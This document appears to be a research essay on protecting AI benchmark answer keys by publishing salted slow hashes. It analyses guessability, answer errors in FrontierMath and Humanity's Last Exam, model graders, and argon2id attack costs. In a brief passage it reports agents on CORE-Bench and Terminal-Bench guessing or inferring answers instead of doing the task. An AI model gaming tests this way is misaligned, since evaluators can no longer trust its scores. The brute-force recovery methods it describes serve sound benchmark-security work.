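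Systematic names are easier for people to read but harder to standardise. The compound most people call acetone is propan-2-one under current IUPAC rules and 2-propanone in many older books. IUPAC now designates one preferred name for many compounds, but a chemist who knows exactly which molecule is meant may still write a different name.

The most practical approach is probably to let the test-taker write any valid SMILES string, then have a program convert it to standard InChI and hash the result. Different SMILES strings for ethanol then produce the same hash, and people and models don't have to write InChI by hand, which is tedious and easy to get wrong.

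The conversion also helps an attacker, who now has to try each molecule only once instead of in every possible spelling. The number of possible strings is practically endless, but the number of molecules to try can be small. A student who works out that the answer has the formula C₄H₁₀O has seven structures to try, ignoring mirror images.

An ordinary hash doesn't conceal an answer that has a canonical form and appears in a public catalogue. Chemists, for example, already publish InChIKeys, which are short hashes of a molecule's InChI that make it easier to search for online. The InChIKey has no salt, and public databases list the keys next to the structures, so anyone can use a catalogued molecule's key to look up its structure.

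### Numbers, units and rounding

A correct numerical answer can have several variants, just as a word can have several spellings. Suppose a question asks for the molar mass of benitoite, which is the mass of one mole (a standard quantity) of the substance. Adding up the atomic masses in BaTiSi₃O₉ gives 413.440 grams per mole with current values to three decimal places, but 413.5 with values rounded to one decimal place, as in many classroom tables. A chemist could also write "413.4 g/mol" or "0.4134 kg/mol", and each version has a different hash.

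The question can specify the unit and the number of decimals, but rounding does not always remove the disagreement. The first chemist gets 413 to the nearest whole number, and the second gets 414. Wherever the test maker puts the boundary between two rounded values, some correct calculations will fall just below it and others just above.

Asking for more decimals makes the answer harder to guess but increases disagreement among experts. A guesser who knows only that the molar mass is between 100 and 1,000 has about 900 whole numbers to try, 9,000 values with one decimal and 90,000 with two. But with two decimals, even the edition of the atomic mass table matters, because slightly older standard masses for silicon and oxygen give 413.45 instead of 413.44. To get the same answer from every expert, the question would have to state which atomic masses to use.

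Whole-number counts avoid rounding. The formula of benitoite, for example, contains exactly nine oxygen atoms, but a guesser would reach nine almost immediately. Large whole numbers have both an obvious canonical form and a large answer space, which is one reason mathematics suits this kind of test.

Human examiners usually allow for small differences by accepting a range of answers. If they accept anything within 1% of the reference value, a guesser who knows the answer only to within a factor of ten can cover all the possible values with about 115 well-spaced guesses. At 5%, about 23 are enough. The wider range allows more correct calculations to pass, but it also makes each guess about five times as likely to be accepted.

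Hashes don't show how close two numbers are, so a hashmark needs another way to accept near answers. The checking program could hash the reply and its two neighbours, so that a reply of 414 is accepted when the answer is 413. In a supervised test, this gives every reply three chances. It doesn't help an attacker who has the published hash, because they have to compute a hash for each number they try anyway. Publishing a separate hash for every accepted answer does help them, because they can compare each guess with all the hashes at once and need to match only one.

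### FrontierMath's guessing rule and its corrections

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is probably the fullest attempt to meet all these requirements. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced several hundred unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. A computer can check every answer, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. The problems also had to be "guessproof", meaning someone who skipped the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Reviewers checked each problem for shortcuts.

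A correct answer can often be written in several ways, so the model submits a short program that returns the answer, and the instructions state what type of object the answer should be. The checking script can then treat (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) and *x*² − 1 as the same formula. Stating the type gives guessers a little information, but this seems worth accepting to prevent misunderstandings.

The 1% rule does not specify how many guesses are allowed or how much expertise the guesser has, and models have reached some correct FrontierMath answers by conjecture. Unlimited guessing is not a practical concern while Epoch AI keeps most of the problems private and scores the answers itself. The rule would be too weak for an answer published as a hash, because anyone could check as many guesses against it as they liked.

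Getting the answers right proved harder than making them hard to guess. In 2024, second reviews of a random sample of FrontierMath problems found errors in about 1 in 20, a rate Besiroglu and colleagues compared to those of other major benchmarks. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The team corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

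Epoch AI calls these errors "small but critical" in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but doesn't break them down by kind. Small errors can easily be critical when the answer has to be exact. If the museum question's author wrote 45 where the calculation needs 46, the answer would be off by more than 160 billion, and every correct reply would be marked wrong.

The jump from 5% to 42% does not necessarily mean that the first reviewers were careless. These problems can take a specialist days to solve, so a reviewer can't easily redo all the work. The collection had also grown since 2024, and by 2026 models could solve most of the problems. When a strong model repeatedly reaches a different answer from the key, reviewers have a good reason to look again, which the first reviewers did not have.

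After the corrections, the ranking of models stayed similar but all scores rose. Using the old version would therefore have made little difference to comparisons between models, but its scores were too low, so it could have missed a model that had crossed a fixed danger threshold.

Epoch AI has since built a set of problems with no answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 open conjectures that a model must prove or disprove in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If the reply were just "true" or "false", a coin toss would be right half the time, but a guess without a proof scores nothing. Because the conjectures are open, there are also no known answers to steal. Of the five models tested, one solved 3% of the problems and the others solved none. The method doesn't extend to factual knowledge, because a fact such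 as the identity of a blue mineral can't be proved in Lean.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Factual questions lack such a check, and the errors in *Humanity's Last Exam* show how much that matters. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the exam's 2,500 difficult questions from specialists in many fields. They told reviewers that each question should have a single, objectively correct answer, but reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

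In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using its own literature-searching agent and independent experts. According to Ríos's summary of the results in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Contradicting published research doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since papers can be wrong too. But the 20% are also a failure for a test that compares exact answers, because two competent experts could reasonably give different answers.

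One question that FutureHouse criticised asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a handful of atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is predicted to be a solid, that it may not be noble, and that published accounts of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. The answer is short, has a standard spelling and would be easy to hash, but it fails because experts don't agree that it is correct.

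The makers responded with their own review and added the results to their paper in September 2025. Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The figure rose to 25%, fairly close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. They argue that disagreement at this level is common in tests of expert knowledge. Even if it is, it is a problem for a hashmark, whose auditor discards questions when the experts' hashes differ. On questions like these, the auditor could lose a quarter to disagreement alone, in addition to any lost to spelling mistakes.

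The way the makers selected questions probably made errors more common. They accepted a question only if leading models failed to give the official answer, and a model that answers correctly will fail this check whenever the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models correctly solve 80% of the other 95. The filter keeps 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. Any test maker who keeps only questions that strong models fail faces the same risk.

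Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tried to repair the whole test in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had faults only in the accompanying explanation, not in the official answer. Among the faults the team labelled in the answers themselves, incorrectness was the most common in every field they analysed, well ahead of ambiguity or bad formatting.

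One example from Zhai and colleagues concerns a technique in which a small, fast language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked what share of the draft would be accepted if both models were the same. The official answer was "less than 1", because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. In theory the share is exactly 1, and Zhai and colleagues substituted that answer. Both answers can be defended because the original wording didn't specify whether the question was about the algorithm or the hardware.

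Models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the questions whose wording or answer the team changed. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 14% to 52%. The team consulted models' answers while making the repairs, so some new answers may be biased towards what models tend to say. But human experts made the final decisions, and a gain this large is hard to explain unless many of the original answers were wrong.

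FutureHouse could find these errors because the answers were public. If the answers had been hashed, an expert whose reply didn't match would not have known whether the official answer was wrong or just written differently. The makers of a hashmark therefore have to find nearly all the errors before publishing it.

### Letting a model compare the answers

Many evaluators now give a second model the correct answer and have it check whether the tested model's reply means the same thing, so that a correct reply isn't rejected for being written differently. The second model can accept "C(C)O" for "CCO", or "about 413 grams per mole" for "413.4 g/mol". Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp both use this method.

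Chandak and colleagues measured how well such grading works using Scott's π, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. It is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. If two graders each mark half the replies correct, they will agree on about half of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, π is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

On mathematics problems, they compared several methods with a reliable program for checking formulas.

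| Grading method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Small model (1.7 billion parameters) with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| Large model (671 billion parameters) with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| The same large model without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |

A small model that is given the correct answer grades much better than a model almost 400 times larger that isn't. This makes sense because comparing two answers is usually easier than solving the problem.

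No program can provide the correct grades for answers in ordinary language, so the researchers had people grade 800 replies from four models on each of two tests, MMLU-Pro and the hardest part of GPQA. They analysed only the questions that both graders considered specific and uniquely answerable, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA. Recent large models that were given the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and a model with 4 billion parameters came close. Strong models without the reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong replies.

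These results apply only to questions with one correct answer, because the researchers had removed the rest. They also did not test what happens when a model tries to fool the grader. A reply such as "benitoite, or possibly fresnoite or bazirite" gives three guesses, and a lenient grader might accept it. Evaluators can reduce this risk by telling the grader to reject any reply that names more than one answer.

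A hashed answer key doesn't allow this tolerance. The grader would have only the question, the reply and a meaningless code, so it would have to judge the reply without a readable answer to compare it with, which is the much weaker method in the table. Giving the grader the readable answer would make hashing pointless, because anyone who downloaded the test would need that answer too.

A second model can still reduce a reply to the bare answer before a program hashes it, but it must not add information that the reply lacks. If the tested model replies "the blue barium mineral named after a Californian county", the second model might write "benitoite" and so supply the knowledge that the test was meant to measure. Because the correct answer is hidden, the second model also can't determine how specific to be, for instance whether to write "Volvo" or "Volvo Buses" for the maker of the B58 bus.

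## How common such questions are in different fields

The LessWrong commenter who objected to hashmarks suspected that few questions have both a very large answer space and a single precise answer. No published study appears to have counted them. Researchers have studied the two properties separately, usually for other reasons, so an estimate has to combine results from different sets of questions.

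The closest thing to a joint count concerns planning. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) turned decisions from AI agents' long engineering and research projects into two-option questions. A model reviewed 4,657 such decisions and rejected 61% of them, following instructions to drop any case without clean evidence for one choice. The researchers then removed 1,080 of the remaining 1,809 because four judge models could all pick the right option without seeing any of the project. Of the 729 left, they kept the 502 on which all four judges chose the expected answer after reading the full record.

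About 11% of the decisions therefore passed both kinds of check. The check for guessing was mild, because a question counted as hard to guess if even one of the four judges got it wrong. These questions have one accepted answer, but the answer space is so small that a random guess is right half the time.

### How often a question has only one answer

The best evidence on how often questions have a single correct answer comes from the exam questions that Chandak and colleagues converted to free-response format. The table shows how many questions remained after each stage.

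| Stage | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 12,000 | 198 |
| Rated by a model as answerable without options | 5,500 | stage skipped |
| Reviewed by people | 800 | 198 |
| Specific, with one correct answer | 493 | 126 |
| Share of reviewed questions kept | 62% | 64% |

In the model stage, DeepSeek-V3 scored each MMLU-Pro question from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 8. They adapted the method from *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (2024), which had used a model to decide which multiple-choice questions could be asked without their options. Two of the researchers then rated every reviewed question from 1 to 5 on whether it was specific enough and whether it had only one answer. A question needed at least 4 on both scales from both raters.

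If 62% of all 5,500 questions had passed the human review, about 28% of MMLU-Pro would have qualified, which is probably an underestimate. The researchers chose a strict cutoff of 8 because it still left them plenty of questions. They also drew the 800 evenly across subjects, although the 5,500 came disproportionately from subjects with numerical answers, where more questions would have passed.

The two reviewers spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five on each GPQA question, and they were not specialists in every subject, so they may not have noticed when some questions had a second correct answer. Chandak and colleagues warn that individual ratings may be noisy for this reason.

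The number of questions fell considerably in law, psychology and history, but less in engineering, mathematics, physics and chemistry. This is to be expected, because a calculation usually has one result, while a question about the main cause of a war may have several defensible answers.

Questions written without answer options are more likely to have a single correct answer, at least according to an automatic check. *A²Search* (2025) collected answers from five search-using models and used software to judge whether the evidence supported any answer other than the official one. The software found a valid alternative for 7.0% of questions in TriviaQA (trivia), 12.7% in Natural Questions (real Google searches) and 19.7% in MuSiQue (questions that take several steps to answer).

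The method can only find alternatives that one of the models gave, so it probably misses many. *AmbigQA* (2020) had people look for other readings of the questions in Natural Questions, and they judged more than half of the questions ambiguous. The share of questions with one answer evidently depends a lot on how hard someone looks for another.

Rewriting questions can remove much of this ambiguity. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) takes its title from a question that doesn't specify which championship, which season or what counts as rich. The researchers found underspecified questions throughout four well-known question sets, and two models scored significantly lower on them than on fully specified ones. The scores improved after the questions were rewritten.

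Many questions that work as multiple choice would be too ambiguous for a hashed answer. In *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), human reviewers judged about 5.5% of 800 multiple-choice questions about British public health advice to be ambiguous or invalid, mostly because a supposedly wrong option was as good as the right one. That is far below the 36–38% that failed Chandak and colleagues' review. The two reviews covered different questions, but the main reason for the gap is probably that a multiple-choice question needs only one right answer among the options shown.

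Questions with a single correct answer are therefore fairly common, and writers can often fix questions that lack one. If guess-resistant questions are rare, the main obstacle must be the need for a large answer space.

### How often the answer is hard to guess

Mathematics seems the most promising field for guess-resistant questions because its answers are exact and there are infinitely many numbers, but question writers favour small ones. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the answers to 7,399 school competition problems from the MATH collection by form.

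| Form of the answer | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Whole number from −10 to 10 | 24.4% |
| Other whole number from −100 to 100 | 23.0% |
| Simple fraction | 7.5% |
| Percentage, or a choice from a few listed values | 1.0% |
| Larger whole number | 16.3% |
| Formula or other expression | 20.9% |
| Anything else | 6.9% |

The researchers count the first four groups, 56% of the problems, as having a small set of possible answers. Always answering "2" would be right 2.7% of the time. The ten most common answers cover 20.6% of the problems, and the top hundred about half. The paper presents these last two figures as the accuracy of picking at random from the list, but no single guess can be right more than 2.7% of the time, so they must be the share of problems whose answer is on the list. If the answers were published as hashes, someone could find about half of them without reading the problems,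 by checking a hundred guesses against each hash.

Harder problems have less predictable answers. The share of problems with a small set of possible answers falls from 69.2% at the easiest of the five difficulty levels to 45.9% at the hardest.

The other 44% of the problems are reasonably safe from guessing in a supervised test, but many would not be if hashes of their answers were published. Someone who can compute a million hashes can try every whole number up to a million, which probably covers most of the larger numbers in the set. Excluding problems whose answers are whole numbers or short decimals leaves about 26% of the problems, mostly those whose answers are formulas. Some of those formulas will also be short and easy to guess.

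University-level problems can also have very few possible answers. According to *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), 26 of 262 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, have only two. For example, the solver may have to decide whether a series converges or which player wins a game. Weaker models scored much better on these problems than on the rest, so the researchers left the two-answer problems out of most comparisons.

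Answers to tasks for AI agents look harder to guess, because an agent works through many steps with tools before it answers. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* by rating records of agents' work on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Guessing is extremely unlikely to work, for example because the agent must write working code |
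| 1 | Guessing is possible in principle but unreasonable in practice |
| 2 | Random or partly informed guesses could succeed at a meaningful rate |
| 3 | The agent clearly guessed or inferred the answer instead of doing the task as intended |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 256 records from three benchmarks, and people checked 79 of them. GPT-5.4 flagged 93% of the cases that people rated 2 or 3, but more than a third of its flags were false positives. Its error rates imply that roughly a fifth of the 256 records deserved a 2 or 3. This estimate is loose because people could see the models' ratings when they gave their own, and many cases were a matter of judgement.

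The guessable tasks that Mohl and colleagues describe come mainly from CORE-Bench, in which an agent reruns the code behind a published study and answers a question about the result. The answer is often a colour, an axis or a label, so there are few plausible options. Agents also guessed typical values, such as "<0.05" for a measure of statistical significance, without finishing the work. One agent could not read a chart but saw that the data covered only two countries, so it picked one. A task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, asked for a program that outputs a single digit, so a random guess has a 10% chance of being right.

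A question can easily be both guessable and vague, although the commenter's objection suggests that questions with few possible answers are at least precise. When a CORE-Bench task asked for the colour of a line and the answer was "blue", the grader rejected "light blue" and the equivalent colour code. Other tasks did not state how many digits to report.

### Planted answers in computer security

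Computer security has an unusual advantage because the person who sets a task can often choose its answer. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organisers hide a piece of text called the flag behind a deliberately flawed cipher or server. A player who finds the flaw can recover the flag and submit it as proof. The flag doesn't need to convey any knowledge, so it could be any text.

A flag made of sixteen random lowercase letters and digits, for example, has about 8 × 10²⁴ possible values. No one could try more than a tiny fraction of them, and expertise would not help rank them. An expert who exploits the flaw still obtains the one exact string.

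Real flags are often less random. In *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of cryptography skills with 150 capture-the-flag challenges, one flag is "Euclid the goat" with digits in place of some letters. The challenge involves the RSA cipher, and a specialist might conceivably think of the phrase because Euclid's algorithm is a standard tool for attacking misused RSA. If each of the 13 letters could be written normally or as one particular digit, there would be 2¹³ = 8,192 spellings, which a computer could hash almost instantly.

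Players can sometimes check guesses even without a published hash. In the simplest form of RSA, for example, anyone can encrypt a guessed flag with the public key and compare the result with the encrypted text in the challenge files. A random flag solves this problem too, and a test maker can usually insert one by rerunning the program that generated the challenge.

Another security test that Mohl and colleagues examined, CVE-Bench, does use random secrets. In one task, the agent must break into a web server and retrieve a 32-character code with about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. In another task, though, the agent used a key that programmers had written into real software, apparently because it remembered the key from its training, which it couldn't have done with a newly generated key.

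Not every question in the field has an exact string as its answer. *AICrypto* also has 135 multiple-choice questions and 30 problems that ask for a proof. Two models grade the proofs against detailed instructions from experts. In some CVE-Bench tasks, any of several kinds of damage to a system counts as success, including changing as much of a database as possible, which no single string describes.

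### The fields compared

The table gives rough estimates of how many candidate answers someone with partial expertise would need to list in different fields. The number depends on the question.

| Field | Answer asked for | Realistic candidate list | Is there only one answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Number or formula | From two to practically unlimited | Nearly always |
| Theoretical physics | Calculated value or formula | From a handful to practically unlimited | Yes, if the question fixes conventions and rounding |
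| Computer security | Flag | 8,192 spellings of one guessed phrase, or 10²⁴ and more if random | Yes |
| Chemistry | Name of a common compound | Hundreds or thousands | Yes, if the question fixes the naming system |
| Chemistry | Structure of a molecule | 7 for C₄H₁₀O, 366,319 for C₂₀H₄₂ | Usually |
| Molecular biology | Name of a human gene | Dozens, from about 20,000 | Often several genes fit |
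| Molecular biology | First 20 bases of a human gene | The same as for the gene's name | Yes, if the question fixes the version of the gene |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Cause of a failure | About a dozen | Often not |
| Planning | Best next step | Two to a few dozen | Often not |

Physics questions share the strengths of mathematics questions and some of their weaknesses. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy, a measure of disorder, when nitrogen gas slowly doubles its volume in an ideal, reversible process. The official answer is zero, because the surroundings lose exactly as much entropy as the gas gains. The question has infinitely many possible answers in principle, but many guessers would try zero first. One model correctly calculated the gas's own gain, 2.89 joules per kelvin, but got the question wrong because it missed the word "total".

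In chemistry, questions that ask for a structure are harder to guess than questions that ask for a name, provided the molecule is large. The number of possible structures grows very quickly with size. Ignoring mirror images, C₁₀H₂₂ has 75 possible structures and C₂₀H₄₂ has 366,319. But a chemist who knows how a compound was made, or what it does, can rule out most of them.

Biological sequences are much easier to guess than the number of possible sequences suggests. DNA has four letters, so there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible sequences of 20 bases. But if a question asks for the first 20 bases of a human gene, a guesser can download the sequences of all 20,000 or so protein-coding genes and try the beginning of each. Someone who has narrowed the gene down to a few dozen candidates needs only a few dozen guesses.

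Troubleshooting questions tend to have small answer spaces and more than one correct answer. Suppose an X-ray measurement of powdered benitoite shows all the peaks slightly out of place. The sample may sit too high in the holder, the instrument may be out of alignment, or the mineral may contain impurities that change the spacing of its atoms. Anyone who has used such a machine can list these causes, and more than one may apply. Adding detail to the question can rule out all but one, but it also reduces the number of plausible answers.

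Planning questions may have no single correct answer, because experts can reasonably prefer different next steps. The description of the situation also usually suggests only a few steps. The two-option format in *The Tasteful Agent* fixes the possible answers but makes every question easy to guess.

### A rough combined estimate

Multiplying three shares gives a rough estimate of what fraction of existing exam questions would be suitable: the share with one answer, the share with a large answer space, and the share on which experts agree. The following estimate is only an illustration, because each share comes from a different set of questions.

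For uniqueness, the calculation uses either the 62% of reviewed MMLU-Pro questions that passed or the estimated 28% of the whole set. For the answer space, it uses the share of MATH problems suitable for a supervised test (44%) or for a published hash (26%). For agreement, it uses 82%, because Humanity's Last Exam found an 18% disagreement rate.

| Starting point | Use | One answer | Large answer space | Experts agree | All three |
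|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that a model rates answerable without options | Supervised test | 62% | 44% | 82% | 22% |
| Questions that a model rates answerable without options | Published hash | 62% | 26% | 82% | 13% |
| All multiple-choice questions | Supervised test | 28% | 44% | 82% | 10% |
| All multiple-choice questions | Published hash | 28% | 26% | 82% | 6% |

Multiplying the shares assumes the properties are independent, which they probably aren't. Calculated answers are more likely to be unique and to have a large answer space, so these two properties may occur together more often than the table implies. Experts also tend to disagree about questions with several answers, so the calculation partly counts the same fault twice. Both effects would make the true share higher. In the first row, it could be anywhere from zero, if no question had all three properties, to 44%, if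 every question with a large answer space also had the other two.

Using MATH for the answer space has the opposite effect, because most fields ask for names, causes or choices more often than for formulas, and their lists of candidate answers are shorter. The figures also ignore partial expertise. For biology or laboratory work, even the 6% for a published hash may be optimistic.

The commenter was therefore probably right that most existing questions are unsuitable, especially for a published hash. But 6% of MMLU-Pro would still be about 700 questions, more than many specialised tests contain, so a test maker with a large enough pool can find enough suitable questions even if they are rare.

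### Writing questions to fit

Suitable questions are rare in old exams, but test makers can also write new ones. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians produced 100 research-level questions in six weeks, most of them during a three-day workshop. The instructions required each question to have a "unique, well-defined, unguessable answer". The organisers considered an answer unguessable if a reader who made several guesses without working out any details should have no realistic chance of getting it right.

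One of the questions is how many arrangements of 20 numbers avoid two particular patterns and have exactly 30 pairs out of order. It has only one answer, everyone writes that answer the same way, and the wording doesn't narrow the possibilities to a short list. Mathematicians can produce problems like this fairly easily by applying a known method to a case large enough to make the result unpredictable.

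Even so, the organisers report that it was sometimes hard to make questions unguessable, and several turned out to have very few possible answers. An AI-assisted review also led to 12 rewordings, most of them minor, and the removal of three questions. The contributors later corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given. About 7% of the questions that reached the review thus had a serious fault, even though specialists had written them for this purpose.

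A model with partial knowledge may find the answer to a question through repeated attempts, even when an uninformed reader could not guess it. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 answered the Leipzig questions correctly in 15% of its attempts, but with 20 attempts at each question it solved 44 of the 100 at least once. It answered 19 of those correctly no more than three times each. The organisers have published only the questions. If they also published hashes of the answers, anyone could recover many of the answers by checking a model's repeated attempts against the hashes.

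Guess-resistant questions can still be easy for those who know the subject, and that is not a flaw in a test of knowledge. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 91 of the questions in one attempt each, with access to web search and the ability to run code.

The extra effort per question seems manageable. In *AICrypto*, Wang and colleagues estimate that experts spent 300 hours collecting and checking the 150 capture-the-flag challenges and finding solutions, or two hours each. The multiple-choice questions took a little under an hour each. But the challenges came from existing competitions, so writing new ones would presumably take longer.

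Guess-resistant questions work best when the writer can calculate an answer or plant one. A writer who needs to test a fact about the world has much less freedom. For example, asking for benitoite's density to four digits would test different knowledge from asking someone to recognise the mineral. Laboratory troubleshooting is even harder to test this way, because the knowledge that matters is often which of a dozen familiar causes to check first.

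## Making each guess more expensive

When a fact has only a dozen plausible alternatives, a test maker can't lengthen the list of candidates, but they can make each guess require more effort or limit how many guesses people can check.

With an ordinary hash, each guess takes almost no time. Eight high-end graphics cards computed 221 billion hashes a second with SHA-256, a widely used fast hash function, according to Specops' *[New Research] Does Argon2 Mean Your Password is Uncrackable?*, a 2026 test by a company that sells password-security software. At that rate, the cards could try all 6,226 mineral names in about 30 billionths of a second.

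### A deliberately slow hash

Bricman recommends argon2id, a variant of Argon2, which won an international password-hashing competition in 2015. *RFC 9106*, the function's public specification by Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues, describes roughly the following calculation.

1. The computer mixes the answer, the salt and the settings into a short starting code.
2. It fills a large area of memory with blocks of 1,024 bytes, and computes each block from the one before it and another earlier one.
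3. It goes over the whole memory again as many times as the settings require, and changes every block on each pass.
4. It condenses the last blocks into the final hash.

For most of the calculation, the contents of one block determine which earlier block comes next. There is no way to predict which blocks will be needed, so the computer has to keep them all. An attacker could save memory by discarding some blocks and recomputing them when necessary, but this quickly becomes impractical. In *Argon2*, their original paper on the design, Biryukov, Dinu and Khovratovich estimated that, for a single pass, keeping a quarter of the blocks would take about 20 times as much computation, and keeping a sixth would take about 4,660 times as much.

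The memory requirement takes away the usual advantage of graphics cards, which have thousands of small processors but little memory for each. In the Specops test, the eight cards computed only about 490 argon2id hashes a second, while a single server processor that cost less than one of the cards reached 730. Specops used different software on the two machines and doesn't state the argon2id settings, so these figures can't be used to estimate how fast an attacker could crack a hashmark. But they suggest that an attacker gains little by buying special hardware.

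Bricman proposes 100 MiB of memory (about 105 million bytes) and says that his settings produce around one hash a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. For the other setting, the number of "rehashings", one version of his proposal gives 32 and another gives 128. The note on the paper's revision of 25 December 2023 mentions a corrected erratum, so 128 is probably the intended figure.

Neither 128 nor 32 rehashings seems to take a minute, if a rehashing means one pass over the memory. Biryukov and colleagues measured 1.6 processor cycles per byte on a 1.8 GHz core, or about 0.09 seconds for one pass over 100 MiB. Running time is proportional to the number of passes, so 128 passes would take about 12 seconds and 32 about 3 seconds. Gupta (2026), in *The Complete Guide to Password Hashing*, timed several smaller settings on a 2019 laptop processor. Scaling his results up to 100 MiB gives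 estimates of 20 to 30 seconds for 128 passes and 5 to 8 seconds for 32.

A test maker can easily fix the error by adding passes. On Gupta's laptop, a one-minute run would need roughly 250 to 400 passes. *RFC 9106* recommends choosing the amount of memory first, then timing the function with different numbers of passes and using the largest number that keeps the running time acceptable.

A test maker can't change the hash settings in copies of a hashmark that people have already downloaded, so the settings have to make guessing slow enough even on the computers of ten years later. A website can hash a password again with slower settings the next time the user logs in.

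### What an attack costs

Processor time is cheap to rent. AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* lists 4 cents an hour for extra time on one virtual processor of a T4g machine. Holori's *AWS c8g.12xlarge Price* (2026) lists $1.914 an hour for a machine with 48 virtual processors, or about 4 cents each. The table below treats a virtual processor as one core and assumes Bricman's speed of one hash a minute.

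| Candidates | Time on one core | Cost | Time on 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 hour | $0.04 | 1 minute |
| 6,000 (nearly all minerals) | 100 hours | $4 | 6 minutes |
| 1 million | 1.9 years | $667 | 17 hours |
| 100 million | 190 years | $66,667 | 69 days |

The costs in the table are for trying the whole list. If all the candidates are equally likely, a guesser will on average find the answer about halfway through and pay half as much. If a hash takes 12 to 30 seconds instead of a minute, the cost falls to between a fifth and a half of the table's figures.

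So the beginner who knows nothing about minerals can still find the name for $4. The LessWrong commenter thought thousands or even millions of guesses would usually be feasible, and that remains true with slow hashing. A million guesses would take almost two years on one core, but an attacker can rent a thousand cores and have the answer the next day.

Making the hash even slower would also slow down honest evaluators, who have to compute it to score replies. If one hash takes *c* seconds of computing time, an evaluator who scores one reply uses *c* seconds and a guesser who tries *k* candidates uses *kc*. The guesser needs *k* times as much computing time per question as the evaluator, however slow the hash is.

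Over a whole test, slow hashing costs the evaluator more than it costs someone guessing a single answer. If each hash takes a minute, an evaluator with 1,000 questions computes 1,000 hashes for 67 cents, while a guesser with 60 candidates for one answer computes at most 60 hashes for 4 cents. To make those 60 guesses cost $10,000, the test maker would need each hash to take almost six months on one core. Scoring one model once would then cost the honest evaluator about $167,000.

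A less extreme slowdown is feasible. At an hour per hash, an evaluator would pay $40 to score a model on 1,000 questions, which many could afford, and a guesser would pay $240 to try 6,000 minerals. Bricman argues that experts and evaluators would accept mild inconvenience for security, which seems right. But measuring pass@100 may require up to 100 hashes per question, so a very slow hash also discourages the measurement that best shows how much an attacker could extract.

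Slow hashing may be more useful against someone who wants to train a model to pass the test. Bricman thinks such a model could be more dangerous than the answers themselves, because it could help with other questions. Training usually requires checking a great many replies, and a hashmark only shows whether each one is completely right. But the trainer can save the result of each check, so a model that keeps repeating the same few names takes little computation to check.

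### What happens to weak passwords

Password research has examined how much a slow hash helps when the secret is easy to guess. In *Evaluating Argon2 Adoption and Effectiveness in Real-World Software*, Tippe and Berner (2025) simulated attackers with a fixed budget for each account. They used 16.4 million passwords of at least eight characters from the RockYou leak.

| Hash function | Accounts opened for $1 each |
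|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 99.8% |
| Argon2 with 46 MiB | 98.8% |
| Argon2 with 2,048 MiB | 96.9% |

Slow hashing had little effect for these passwords. It had more effect for an artificial set of much stronger passwords, where the 46 MiB setting reduced the number of opened accounts by 42.5% compared with SHA-256.

The simulation probably understates Argon2's strength. Tippe and Berner derived the price of a hash from the economics of cryptocurrency mining, and their own check, based on the electricity used by ordinary processors, gave a price about 150,000 times higher. At Gupta's speed and the cloud price above, $1 buys about 790,000 guesses at the 46 MiB setting. By Tippe and Berner's estimate of password strength, that is too few to guess the median password in RockYou, a collection known for weak passwords, which takes around 3.4 million guesses. The same $1 would cover the list of minerals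 more than a hundred times, so a mineral's name is weaker than most RockYou passwords.

### What salting protects

Salting raises the cost of cracking a whole answer key, but not of cracking a single answer. For a test with 1,000 questions whose answers are all minerals, cracking the whole key would cost $4 without salt and $4,000 with it. Cracking just one answer would cost $4 either way.

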